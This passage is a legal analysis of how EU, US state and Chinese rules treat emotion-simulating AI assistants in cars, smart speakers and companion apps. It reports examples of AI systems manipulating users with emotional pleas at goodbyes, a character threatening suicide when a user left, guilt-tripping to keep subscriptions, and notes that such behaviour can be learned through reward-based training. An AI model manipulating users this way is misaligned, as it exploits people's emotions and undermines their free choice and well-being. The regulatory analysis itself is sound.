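The taxi case is simpler because anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally. A self-employed taxi driver who lets the car detect passengers' moods has a duty that the mother doesn't have, even if they own the same car model.

The Commission's guidance on this duty gives no example of a car, and its closest example is a computer game that tells players, before it starts, that it records their faces and captures their emotions. Most players use the game privately at home, so they can't be the deployers. The example makes most sense if the game company is the deployer, and a carmaker that runs a connected assistant is in much the same position. The Commission doesn't draw this conclusion itself, and a carmaker could dispute it.

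Even a carmaker that accepts the duty can't fulfil it with a message when the owner sets up the car, because each person has their own first exposure and the boy wasn't there for the setup. The Commission's other example suits passengers better. In it, an exhibition room has cameras that sort visitors by age and a visible notice at every entrance. In a car, the equivalent could be a symbol beside the camera with a few words of explanation, or a spoken sentence when somebody new gets in. A paragraph in the owner's manual or a page deep in the settings menu would not be enough.

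As the exhibition example shows, the duty also covers biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their biometric data. A company whose voice system estimates age and gender as well as emotional state, as JD.com's does, may have to tell users about all three.

A guest in a home with a smart speaker is in a similar position to the boy in the back seat. The host is not a deployer. The company that runs the assistant on its own servers is more likely to count as a deployer than a carmaker whose software runs inside the car, because it has more control over how the assistant is used. This matters only if the speaker infers emotions from voices, and Amazon does not say that Alexa does.

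The EU could easily close the gap by requiring providers to build the notice into the product, as it already does for the notice that users are dealing with a machine.

### What an assistant must say about itself

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Because the duty falls on the provider, it applies to assistants in family cars regardless of who the deployer is. NIO, Mercedes-Benz and Amazon must all comply for the assistants they offer in the EU.

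The notice concerns only the machine's "artificial, non-human nature". Article 50(1) does not require the provider to add that the assistant's feelings are simulated, and the Commission does not ask for such a statement in its long discussion of voice assistants, avatars and AI companions. "I'm an AI, and I'm so sorry you had a hard day" would satisfy the rule, though it arguably works against the rule's purpose, which is to help people decide how far to trust the system.

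Simulated emotion doesn't make a system high-risk either. In its May draft, the European Commission notes that the Act doesn't specifically class language-based AI companions as high-risk. A companion could become high-risk if its maker intends it to recognise emotions from voice or video calls. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that the debate focuses too much on emotion recognition and neglects "emulated empathy", by which chatbots appear to care and draw people into confiding in them.

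A provider doesn't have to tell users that they are dealing with a machine if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly and would limit it to cases where "almost no doubt" remains. It also holds that a provider can't rely on the exception if the public can use the system and that public includes children, older people or others for whom the fact is less obvious. Families with children use most cars and smart speakers, so these products may not qualify, even though hardly anyone thinks a car's assistant is human.

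The factors the Commission considers include visible mechanical parts, which make it more obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, and a human-sounding voice, which makes it less obvious. NOMI's head, a ball with motors, is therefore easier to defend as obviously artificial than the human-like figure that Mercedes-Benz drivers can choose, though a natural voice weakens the case for both. AI built into a home appliance is exempt if it only helps to operate that appliance. This exemption would cover a washing machine that discusses stains but not Alexa, which will discuss almost anything. A route planner that gives one answer to one request falls outside Article 50(1) altogether, because it doesn't hold an exchange.

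The Commission suggests a spoken sentence at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A chime alone isn't enough, nor is a vague word like "assistant". Amazon's Terms of Use state that machine-learning models produce Alexa's responses, but this would therefore not be enough without a notice in the conversation or on the device.

The Commission's guidelines are less clear about how often the assistant has to say this. In most cases, the Commission accepts one prominent notice before a person's first interaction, but elsewhere it asks for at least one at the start of an interactive session, and a driver may begin several sessions a day. A car also can't tell whether a new passenger is speaking unless it recognises voices, which would mean processing more biometric data. A permanent label on the screen would avoid both problems.

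Emotional design matters to the law mainly because the Commission expects periodic reminders where users may become attached or dependent, such as with AI companions. The Commission also mentions long conversations in which people may express distress. A satnav with a pleasant voice hardly fits these cases. But NIO has named attachment as one of its aims for NOMI, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that attachment is unlikely.

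The assistant must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks about its nature. The question "Are you a real person?" clearly triggers this duty. If a child asks "Are you really sad?", the assistant must at least make clear that it is a machine, but the guidelines don't require it to say whether it is really sad.

When the assistant phones a restaurant to book a table, the Commission wants it to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is calling.

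A separate rule, Article 50(2), requires providers to mark synthetic speech and other generated content in a machine-readable form. Drivers can't hear the mark. The Omnibus gave existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add it. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains that this extension did not cover the machine notice.

Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone affected can complain to the national authority, so the boy's parents could do so even though they have no contract with the carmaker.

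### Testing a pleading farewell against the ban on manipulation

Another prohibition, Article 5(1)(a), bans certain manipulative AI. The European Commission breaks the ban down into four conditions, and a practice must meet all of them. This applies even to apparently obvious targets, such as companion apps that answer a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!"

The first condition is that a company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Any companion app or car assistant sold in the EU meets this condition.

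The second condition is that the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A plea isn't subliminal, because the user reads or hears every word. It could well be manipulative, a term the Commission applies to techniques that undermine people's free choice, often by exploiting psychological weaknesses. A technique can be manipulative even if users notice it, because people may recognise an attempt to influence them and still be unable to resist. "I need you" is also false, so it may be deceptive.

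The ban can apply even if the company didn't plan the plea. A system can learn manipulative behaviour from its training data, or from training that rewards it. This matters for companion apps, where it is often unclear whether anyone designed the farewells. The Commission makes an exception for incidental behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions against harm.

The third condition is that the technique aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect. Material distortion means noticeably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. A similar plea added 26 seconds in the Harvard experiment, which looks like the minor influence the Commission wants to leave out. The condition is easier to meet when someone who has used a companion app for months decides not to delete it after such a plea. Authorities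 normally consider the average person in the group affected, but the Commission allows them to look at individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

The last condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it must have occurred or be reasonably likely. The Commission judges its significance by how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects add up. Half a minute of unwanted conversation is far from significant harm. Short-lived effects may count if they occur often, but even a daily plea would take up only a few minutes of the user's time a month.

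One of the Commission's examples of psychological harm is a companion app that imitates human emotions, makes users emotionally dependent, encourages behaviour resembling addiction and potentially contributes to suicide. A clingy farewell is far less serious than this, though it could be one part of such a pattern. The character that threatened to kill itself when a user tried to break up with it comes closer to the Commission's example. An authority would have to show a plausible link between such messages and the harm, and establish whether the company could have foreseen it. The month-long British trial found no measurable damage to well-being from warm chatbots, which would help a company defend an ordinary warm persona, but it didn't test pleas or threats.

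A single plea to an adult is therefore probably legal under Article 5(1)(a). The Commission advises reading the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines. But a company that knew its companion was making vulnerable users dependent and let the pleas continue would be taking a serious risk.

A car assistant would most likely plead with the owner when they try to cancel a subscription. If the assistant looks hurt and the owner keeps paying €10 a month, the plea has changed the owner's decision, but €120 a year is unlikely to amount to significant harm.

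The Act gives children stronger protection. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's examples include an AI system that simulates human-like emotional responses and fosters unhealthy attachment in children. A home assistant that tells a seven-year-old it will be lonely tonight is much closer to this example than one that tells an adult the same thing.

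Loneliness by itself is not one of the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b), because it can affect anyone, regardless of social or economic group. An adult who drives home alone every night and talks to the car for company can rely only on the general ban.

### Consumer law asks for less harm

The EU's older consumer protection rules may be more useful against an emotional sales pitch. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. A practice can break these rules without causing significant harm, and without proof that anyone changed their mind.

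When the hurt-looking assistant pleads with a user to keep a €10 subscription, the user's decision is plainly commercial, so the small sum does not rule out a case. An authority would still have to show that the plea was misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair. "I'll be so sad without you" is untrue, but the carmaker could reply that no reasonable adult takes it literally. The Court of Justice weakened that reply in 2024, when it ruled in Compass Banca that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. People who know that a machine has no feelings may still find it hard to refuse its plea.

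The directive also covers the coffee stop. Hiding the commercial purpose of a practice can be a misleading omission if it is likely to affect what people buy. So EU law may require the assistant to disclose that the café paid for the suggestion, although the AI Act doesn't. This rule is harder to apply to a persona's general warmth.

The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 also requires traders to explain a product's main characteristics before the customer is bound by a contract. The European Commission writes that AI may be one of these characteristics in a companion app or a subscription chatbot, and that the duty applies even when the use of AI is obvious. A carmaker that charges for a mood-sensing assistant would be wise to mention the sensing in the sales description, though this would inform only the buyer and not later passengers.

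### The Digital Fairness Act

In October 2024, the Commission finished a review of three consumer directives, including the two above, and concluded that they remain relevant but no longer protect people adequately online, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) by the Dutch law firm AKD. The problems include interfaces that deceive users or encourage addiction, and personalised practices that exploit their weaknesses.

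The planned remedy is a new law called the Digital Fairness Act. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. Parliament and the member states' governments then have to agree on a text, and companies usually get time to adapt, so no assistant has to comply with the law yet.

In January 2026, the Commission told a parliamentary committee that 70% of respondents to its public consultation supported binding EU rules in areas such as manipulative and addictive design, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation*. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure does not measure public opinion.

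Supporters of strict rules argue that the present ones are too hard to enforce. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, calls enforcement too complicated and slow. It also says that companies that make money from advertising or data have a strong incentive to make their services addictive, and that chatbots use "emotional tricks" to keep people engaged. To act against a pleading farewell, for example, an authority would have to prove a manipulative technique, distorted behaviour and harm, largely from conversations that only the company and the user can see.

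The harm may also come from the relationship as a whole rather than from any single message. According to *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots*, some vulnerabilities arise only through months of interaction, so a law that defines vulnerable groups in advance will miss them. A driver may be content when buying the car but start to depend on its assistant after a divorce two years later.

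In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi asks the EU to presume that addictive design is unfair when it removes cues for stopping or uses emotional profiling. The company would then have to show that a plea was fair, and the authority would no longer have to show that it harmed someone. EDRi also wants features that encourage people to spend more time or money to be off by default.

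Companies can reasonably reply that harmful manipulation and unfair selling are already illegal, and that it is too early to know whether the existing rules fail. The AI Act's duty to inform people about emotion recognition is only a few months old, and the high-risk rules don't apply yet. More notices could also lead people to ignore all of them, a risk the Commission acknowledges and calls "banner blindness". Many users also enjoy a warm assistant, which can make a lonely evening easier.

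They can also object that a presumption against emotional profiling would cover useful features, such as a car that detects panic in a driver's voice and gives shorter, calmer directions. Few people would call that addictive. EDRi's wording is aimed at addictive design, but a cautious carmaker might drop the feature rather than argue about where such design begins.

That objection is much weaker against a rule on farewells. The wellness app Flourish shows that an assistant doesn't need to plead with people who are leaving or cancelling. A company that thinks its farewells are harmless could test them on randomly chosen users and publish the results. It already has the conversation records, which a regulator would have to ask for.

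## Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

In the United States, most of the law on simulated emotion comes from the states. New York enacted a law on AI companions in May 2025, and California followed in October. Both laws apply to systems that offer people a relationship, so a company can bring an assistant under them by making it warmer. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has its most detailed rules for systems that read emotions.

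### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like answers in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Anthropomorphic features and the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions count towards that capability. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it can cover a product that its maker never advertised as a companion.

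SB 243's duties fall on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available in California. The operator must clearly notify users that the chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Hardly anyone mistakes a car's assistant for a human, so a carmaker would rarely owe an adult driver this notice. The law doesn't require operators to disclose that the chatbot simulates feelings or reads the user's mood.

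The operator has other duties regardless of who the user is. It must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals it made.

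If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the minor that they are interacting with AI, even if that is obvious. During continuing interactions, it must remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

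A company knows a user's age from a child profile on a speaker, but may not know it from a young voice in the back seat of a car. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) points out that SB 243 doesn't define a continuing interaction or how long a pause would reset the time counted toward a reminder. It's therefore unclear whether a child who asks the kitchen speaker for a song every 20 minutes all afternoon is entitled to one.

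Anyone injured by a violation of California's SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages. State authorities enforced all the chatbot laws already in effect when it passed, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Damages under SB 243 are the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If an operator left out ten reminders and a court counted each as a violation, a child could receive $10,000 even if the actual loss was much smaller. But the child would first have to show that the missing reminders caused an injury, which is difficult because no one has tested whether repeated reminders help.

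### The exclusion for speakers

SB 243 didn't always treat speakers separately. In July 2025, the bill excluded only customer-service bots, as an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows. The final law also excludes certain video game characters and any product that meets all of these conditions:

- It is a stand-alone consumer electronic device.
- It functions as a speaker and voice command interface.
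- It acts as a voice-activated virtual assistant.
- It doesn't sustain a relationship across multiple interactions or generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses in the user.

The last condition depends on the user's emotional response, whether or not the assistant displays emotion itself. News of a cancelled flight is likely to upset a listener even when delivered in a flat voice, and so is a sad song. Read literally, the condition would therefore prevent every speaker on the market from qualifying for the exclusion. A court would probably look for a narrower meaning, such as outputs meant to stir feelings or to make the user feel something towards the assistant. An assistant that simulates emotion would have trouble qualifying under either reading.

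A speaker that loses the exclusion is a companion chatbot only if it also meets the main definition. The exclusion therefore matters only for devices that could meet someone's social needs but don't behave that way in practice. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm ZwillGen reads the exclusions as covering systems only insofar as they "cannot engage emotional or sensitive subjects". That reading fits the video game exclusion, which requires that the bot "cannot discuss" subjects such as mental health. The speaker exclusion uses "does not" instead, so it could cover a device that is able to comfort someone but only sets timers and reports the weather.

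The table applies the statutory text to familiar products. No court decision supports these answers, and the 2019 Alexa entry is hypothetical because the law came later.

| Product | Within the speaker exclusion? | Meets the main definition? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Alexa on an Echo, ordinary voice | Yes | No | Outside the law |
| 2019 Alexa, "disappointed/empathetic" voice | Doubtful | Probably not | Outside the law |
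| Alexa+ on an Echo, Brief style | Arguably | Possibly | Probably outside |
| Alexa+ on an Echo, Sweet style | Probably not | Probably | Probably under the law |
| Car assistant that only finds routes | No | No | Outside the law |
| Car assistant with a warm persona and a memory | No | Probably | Probably under the law |

In 2019, Alexa mostly handled single commands. An empathetic voice that tells a fan about a lost match is designed to affect the fan's feelings, so the speaker could lose its exclusion from companion chatbot rules. But an empathetic tone is hardly enough to make a device capable of meeting social needs.

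Alexa+ can hold long conversations and remember earlier ones, which makes it more likely to count as a companion chatbot. Its Brief style leaves out small talk, so Amazon could argue that in this style it neither keeps up a relationship nor stirs emotions. A court might have to decide whether remembering a customer's food preferences amounts to a relationship.

That argument is much harder to make for the Sweet style, which Amazon promotes as the user's "biggest cheerleader". In *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, the law firm Perkins Coie advises companies to check their position if they personalise conversations or market a tool as supportive or relational, and Amazon does both. Users choose the style from a menu, so the law could cover one household's speaker but not a neighbour's speaker of the same model. It would be simpler for Amazon to meet the duties for every style.

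A car assistant can't easily use SB 243's exclusion for stand-alone devices, because it is built into the vehicle. A simple route finder doesn't need the exclusion, but a capable assistant with a reserved manner might. Alexa+ in the Brief style could be exempt in a home speaker but subject to the law in a BMW, even though it is equally reserved in both. SB 243 also excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as technical assistance. That could exempt an assistant that only explains warning lights, but not one that also chats about the driver's evening.

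### How a warmer assistant comes under the law

Suppose a carmaker starts with an assistant that finds routes in a neutral voice. The carmaker adds a name and a few jokes, which are anthropomorphic features, and then a memory, so the assistant can ask how last week's trip went. Finally, it has the assistant respond to sighs with "I'm sorry the day was hard". By then, the carmaker would struggle to deny that the assistant can meet a social need, though no single change clearly gave it that ability.

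Business lawyers object to this uncertainty. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that the definition may cover harmless website chatbots and virtual assistants. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, adds that companies may not know whether repeated contact with a customer counts as a sustained relationship.

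SB 243 doesn't forbid simulated emotion, but the uncertainty gives carmakers a reason to make their assistants less warm. It isn't a very strong reason, because a large company can afford a crisis protocol and an annual report. Tying these duties to warmth also makes some sense, because people are more likely to confide suicidal thoughts to an assistant that seems to care, and that assistant should be able to refer them to help.

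### New York's three-part definition

New York's law, in force since November 2025, is narrower. The New York State Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

- retaining information from earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and encourage further use
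- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about personal matters.

A carmaker can keep its assistant outside this definition by making sure it never asks unprompted questions about feelings, such as "You sounded sad this morning. Are you feeling better?" The assistant could still remember its driver, show moods, tell jokes and say "I'm so sorry" in a sympathetic voice. Hume AI's personality version, which remembered earlier conversations and encouraged drivers to talk about their feelings, would probably have met the definition.

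The driver's sigh is a harder case because the law doesn't define "prompt". If a sigh counts as a prompt, "Was it a hard day?" may be a direct response to it; otherwise, the question is unsolicited.

New York's law has no exclusion for speakers and doesn't mention vehicles, but it excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency or for research or technical assistance. GM could try to rely on this exclusion because it presents its OnStar assistant through practical examples. NIO would find that harder if it sold NOMI in New York, because it has published its aim of creating attachment.

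*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* also defines "emotional recognition algorithms", more broadly than the EU defines emotion recognition. The term covers emotional signals in text as well as in voices, faces, gait and the body, so it would include NOMI's inference of grief from a couple's messages. But the term only describes technology that an AI companion may use, and the operator has no duty to tell anyone about it. A car that reads moods but never asks about them may fall outside the law altogether.

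### The notice in a moving car

New York requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice when an interaction begins, though the opening notice is required at most once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Unlike California's requirement, New York's applies whether or not anyone could mistake the assistant for a person.

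The notice can be spoken or written. Speech is better in a moving car because it doesn't draw the driver's eyes to a screen, and "You're not talking to a human" takes about two seconds to say. Commuters would hear it before their first conversation of the day, and the assistant could omit it on the way home. On a six-hour drive, a driver who kept talking would hear it again after three hours. It is unclear whether an interaction continues if the driver talks for ten minutes and then listens to music for two hours.

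New passengers raise the same problem as under the EU's rule, since everyone who talks to the assistant for personal use is a user.

In California and New York, as in the EU, an assistant can notify users that it is a machine and still say "I missed you terribly". Washington State also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from generating output that conflicts with this notice. But saying that it missed someone conflicts with the notice only if it implies that the speaker is human.

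Only New York's attorney general can enforce this law. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

### The sentence New York left out

The New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), introduced in March, would have required operators to tell users that the companion is a computer program and not a human being, and that "It is unable to feel human emotion". They would have had to speak the notice or display it in bold capitals of at least 16 points, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. The law enacted in May kept the timing but dropped the sentence about emotion.

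The bill's definition was also broader. To qualify, a system had to retain information, ask questions, give advice and hold simulated conversations about personal well-being, but its questions didn't have to be unprompted or about emotions. The bill would have let people sue if a violation caused them physical injury through self-harm, or physical or financial harm by someone else.

The full notice takes about eight seconds to read aloud. That is tolerable once a day but would sound odd right after "I'm so sorry". No one knows whether the notice would have made anyone less attached.

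### New York's ban on simulated feelings for minors

In October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that goes much further for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul said there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped", according to Gioino's *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (2026). The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists 12 "unsafe" features, including any output suggesting that the system is a real or fictional character that is human, is alive or "experiences human emotions".

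The law applies to generative AI that people can talk or write to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, and it doesn't exclude smart speakers. It probably covers Alexa+ and any car assistant built on a large language model, with or without a persona. An assistant made available solely for technical help, such as help with a car's functions, is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics.

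These invented lines show how the list might apply to a child:

| What the assistant says | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "12 degrees, rain from three." | Allowed | No listed feature |
| "I'm so happy you're home!" | Banned | Suggests human emotion |
| "You seem sad today. What's wrong?" | Banned if unprompted | Unsolicited question about feelings |
| "You were nervous about your test last week. How did it go?" | Banned | Uses personal information from an earlier session |
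| "That's the cleverest question I've ever heard!" | Banned | Flattery |
| "Don't go yet, I'll be lonely." | Banned | Emotional appeal |

Telling users that they are talking to a machine wouldn't make the banned lines legal. The ban covers the pleas that companion apps make when users try to say goodbye, but also lines that many parents would find harmless or kind. Mini's animated dog Spike could fall under the ban if its answers suggest that it is alive. The month-long British trial of warm chatbots is weak evidence on whether such a broad ban is necessary, because all its participants were adults.

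The law's text also affects adults, although news reports describe it as protecting people under 18. Under section 1801, an operator may provide the listed features only if the user isn't a known minor and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. Amazon may therefore have to check an adult's age before Alexa can express "pure joy" in New York. Without this check, a company could avoid knowing that a user was a child by never asking.

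Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, the operator must offer more than one way to check age. At least one must work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. The operator can take users' word for their age only if they say they are minors. It must then delete the information immediately, unless another law requires the operator to keep it.

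Age checks work better for an app with one account holder than for a family car. A mother may have proved her age when she set up the assistant, but her son can talk to it from the back seat. On a literal reading of the law, the carmaker can't let the assistant simulate feelings towards him, because it hasn't determined that he isn't a minor. The carmaker could use voice recognition, which means collecting more data about children, or make the assistant neutral whenever an unverified person speaks, but it would be easier to switch off simulated emotion throughout New York.

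The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, refunds for customers and the company's profits from the violation. A court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

### Adam's Law in California

California tightened its rules in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. Companies face much the same choice in New York.

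California's law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Developers must also assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. An audit could reveal more about a persona than a notice would, because the auditor can compare what a company promises with what its chatbot does.

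Adam's Law amends section 22602 of SB 243, which contains the machine notice and the duties towards minors, and adds a separate chapter (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). It does not change section 22601, which contains the definition of a companion chatbot and the speaker exclusion.

In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill unless it was amended, but called it an important step in the right direction. OpenAI supported the law that passed, saying it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools. Adam's parents also welcomed it. In a statement published by the California State Senate, they said companies had released companion chatbots to children with "vastly inadequate" protections.

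### Speakers and manipulation in other states

By mid-2026, about a dozen states had companion chatbot laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve but names eleven. All eleven require some reminder that the user is dealing with AI. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require one every three hours for all users, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require this only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

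The states differ more in how they treat speakers. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) excludes them with the same condition about emotion as California's law. Oregon excludes stand-alone speakers and voice assistants without that condition, so an Echo set to the Sweet style would be exempt in Oregon but probably not in Washington or California. None of these definitions mentions cars.

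In Washington, a customer-service bot loses its exclusion only if it both sustains a relationship and produces outputs likely to elicit emotions, while a speaker loses its exclusion by doing either. A shop's chatbot could therefore express strong regret about a lost parcel and keep its exclusion, provided it didn't build a lasting relationship with the customer.

Colorado took another approach while drafting its law. An April 2026 version of the bill excluded voice assistants for consumer devices, however warm they sounded, if they couldn't produce sexually explicit material or maintain a dialogue about suicide. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* changed "maintain" to "encourage", which makes sense, since an assistant has to talk about suicide to direct a suicidal person to help. The Senate amended the bill further before it passed. The final act bars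 operators from giving minors points or rewards for engagement. It also requires operators to take technically feasible steps to prevent statements that simulate emotional dependence (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026).

Washington has the longest list of manipulative techniques, all of which concern minors. Besides simulated loneliness or guilt at a goodbye, it includes:

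- prompting the user to return for emotional support
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- discouraging breaks
- presenting gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship.

The last item comes closest to regulating a persona's role in selling. It would stop an animated character from telling a child that they can stay friends only if the family renews a subscription. It wouldn't cover a friendly sponsored suggestion to order pizza, because that suggestion doesn't depend on the relationship.

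These lists cover emotional pleas more clearly than the "one more thing" hook, which kept people talking longest in the Harvard experiments. Washington bans techniques that make the chatbot engage in or prolong an emotional relationship, but a user can be curious about an unfinished remark without having such a relationship. A lawyer could still argue that the hook discourages breaks. Oregon bans variable rewards that maximise engagement, which might cover a chatbot that only sometimes has something interesting to add. Neither state's list names the hook, and neither list protects adults.

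Critics find such lists too vague. *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, calls for clear, objective requirements for specific product features and a narrow legal defence for companies that comply in good faith. The request is reasonable, because an engineer can test whether a reminder appears every hour but not whether praise is "excessive". But a list of forbidden sentences would be easy to evade, since a language model can phrase the same plea in thousands of ways.

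Another objection is that lawmakers are deciding which relationships are healthy. *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, says that these bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". That description fits a required reminder to a lonely adult better than it fits a ban on a smart speaker telling a ten-year-old that it will miss her.

### Federal inquiries and the threat to state laws

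The Federal Trade Commission's study, begun in September 2025, deals more directly with how companies make money from personas. The agency sent orders to seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, and also asked how they develop and approve characters and test for harm. Amazon and the carmakers did not receive orders.

The companies must answer the agency, but the orders don't require them to tell users anything. Similar orders to Amazon and GM could answer questions that their published figures don't, such as whether customers with a warmer assistant buy more.

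Authorities can also use older consumer laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. A carmaker whose assistant meets no legal definition of a companion could still face a deception claim if it misled customers about what the assistant does.

Congress has done little by comparison. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, describe the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that defines AI companions by the developer's intent, meaning whether the company designed or marketed the system to simulate an interpersonal or emotional relationship. Under that test, NIO's stated aim of attachment would be strong evidence that its assistant is a companion. A reserved assistant would not be covered, even if some owners grew fond of it. A company could lower its risk of being covered by toning down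 its advertising without changing the product.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The order doesn't override state law the way an act of Congress could. The task force would have to persuade judges that a law interferes with trade between states or violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

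Gluck notes that Oregon's limits on what a chatbot may express to minors could raise First Amendment concerns, and New York's ban on suggesting human emotions is broader. A short, factual notice that the chatbot is a machine should be easier to defend. California, New York and Washington provide that if a court strikes down one part of their companion laws, the rest remains in force. Oregon's law has no such provision. Successful challenges could therefore remove the limits on simulated emotion and leave the notices in place.

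## China's rules on human-like interaction services

China directly regulates emotional interaction with AI, for adults as well as children. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and four other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

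An assistant in China may still sound happy or sorry. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that the Measures target the improper manipulation of users through simulated feelings, not emotional expression or a humanlike appearance as such.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 2 covers companies that use AI to offer the public in China a service of continuous emotional interaction, in which the AI imitates a human being's personality traits, patterns of thinking and style of communication. Each part of the definition leaves something out:

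- The public in China: a company's internal tools probably fall outside the Measures, and so do services run from abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).
- Imitating a person: software that turns speech into text doesn't do this, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* points out about the same phrase in the draft.
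- Continuous: Duan and colleagues call this the dividing line. A single chat with a customer-service bot is outside it, and long-term companionship is inside.
- Emotional interaction: Article 2 says that this includes care, companionship and support through text, images, sound or video, but doesn't define it further.

The Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education, research and similar services, but only if these don't involve continuous emotional interaction. The exclusion therefore removes almost nothing that the definition would otherwise cover. For example, a maths tutor that only explains fractions would fall outside the definition even without the exclusion. The Measures may still cover a tutor that asks its pupil every evening how they are coping.

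### What a provider must do

Most of the duties towards users depend on what the user is doing or feeling:

| Situation | The provider's duty |
|---|---|
| Anyone uses the service | Tell them that they are dealing with AI and not a person |
| Every two hours of continuous use | Remind them, in the conversation or a pop-up, to watch the time |
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Remind them prominently that AI generates the replies |
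| Extreme emotions | Calm them and encourage them to seek help |
| Clear danger to life or health, or a major financial loss | Step in with help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| A request to leave | Stop promptly, without prolonging the interaction to keep them |

China's rules require a provider to tell users they are interacting with a machine even when that is obvious, whereas the EU and California make an exception for obvious cases. But China's rules don't require the provider to disclose that the feelings are simulated, that it estimates the user's mood, or that it uses the persona to sell something.

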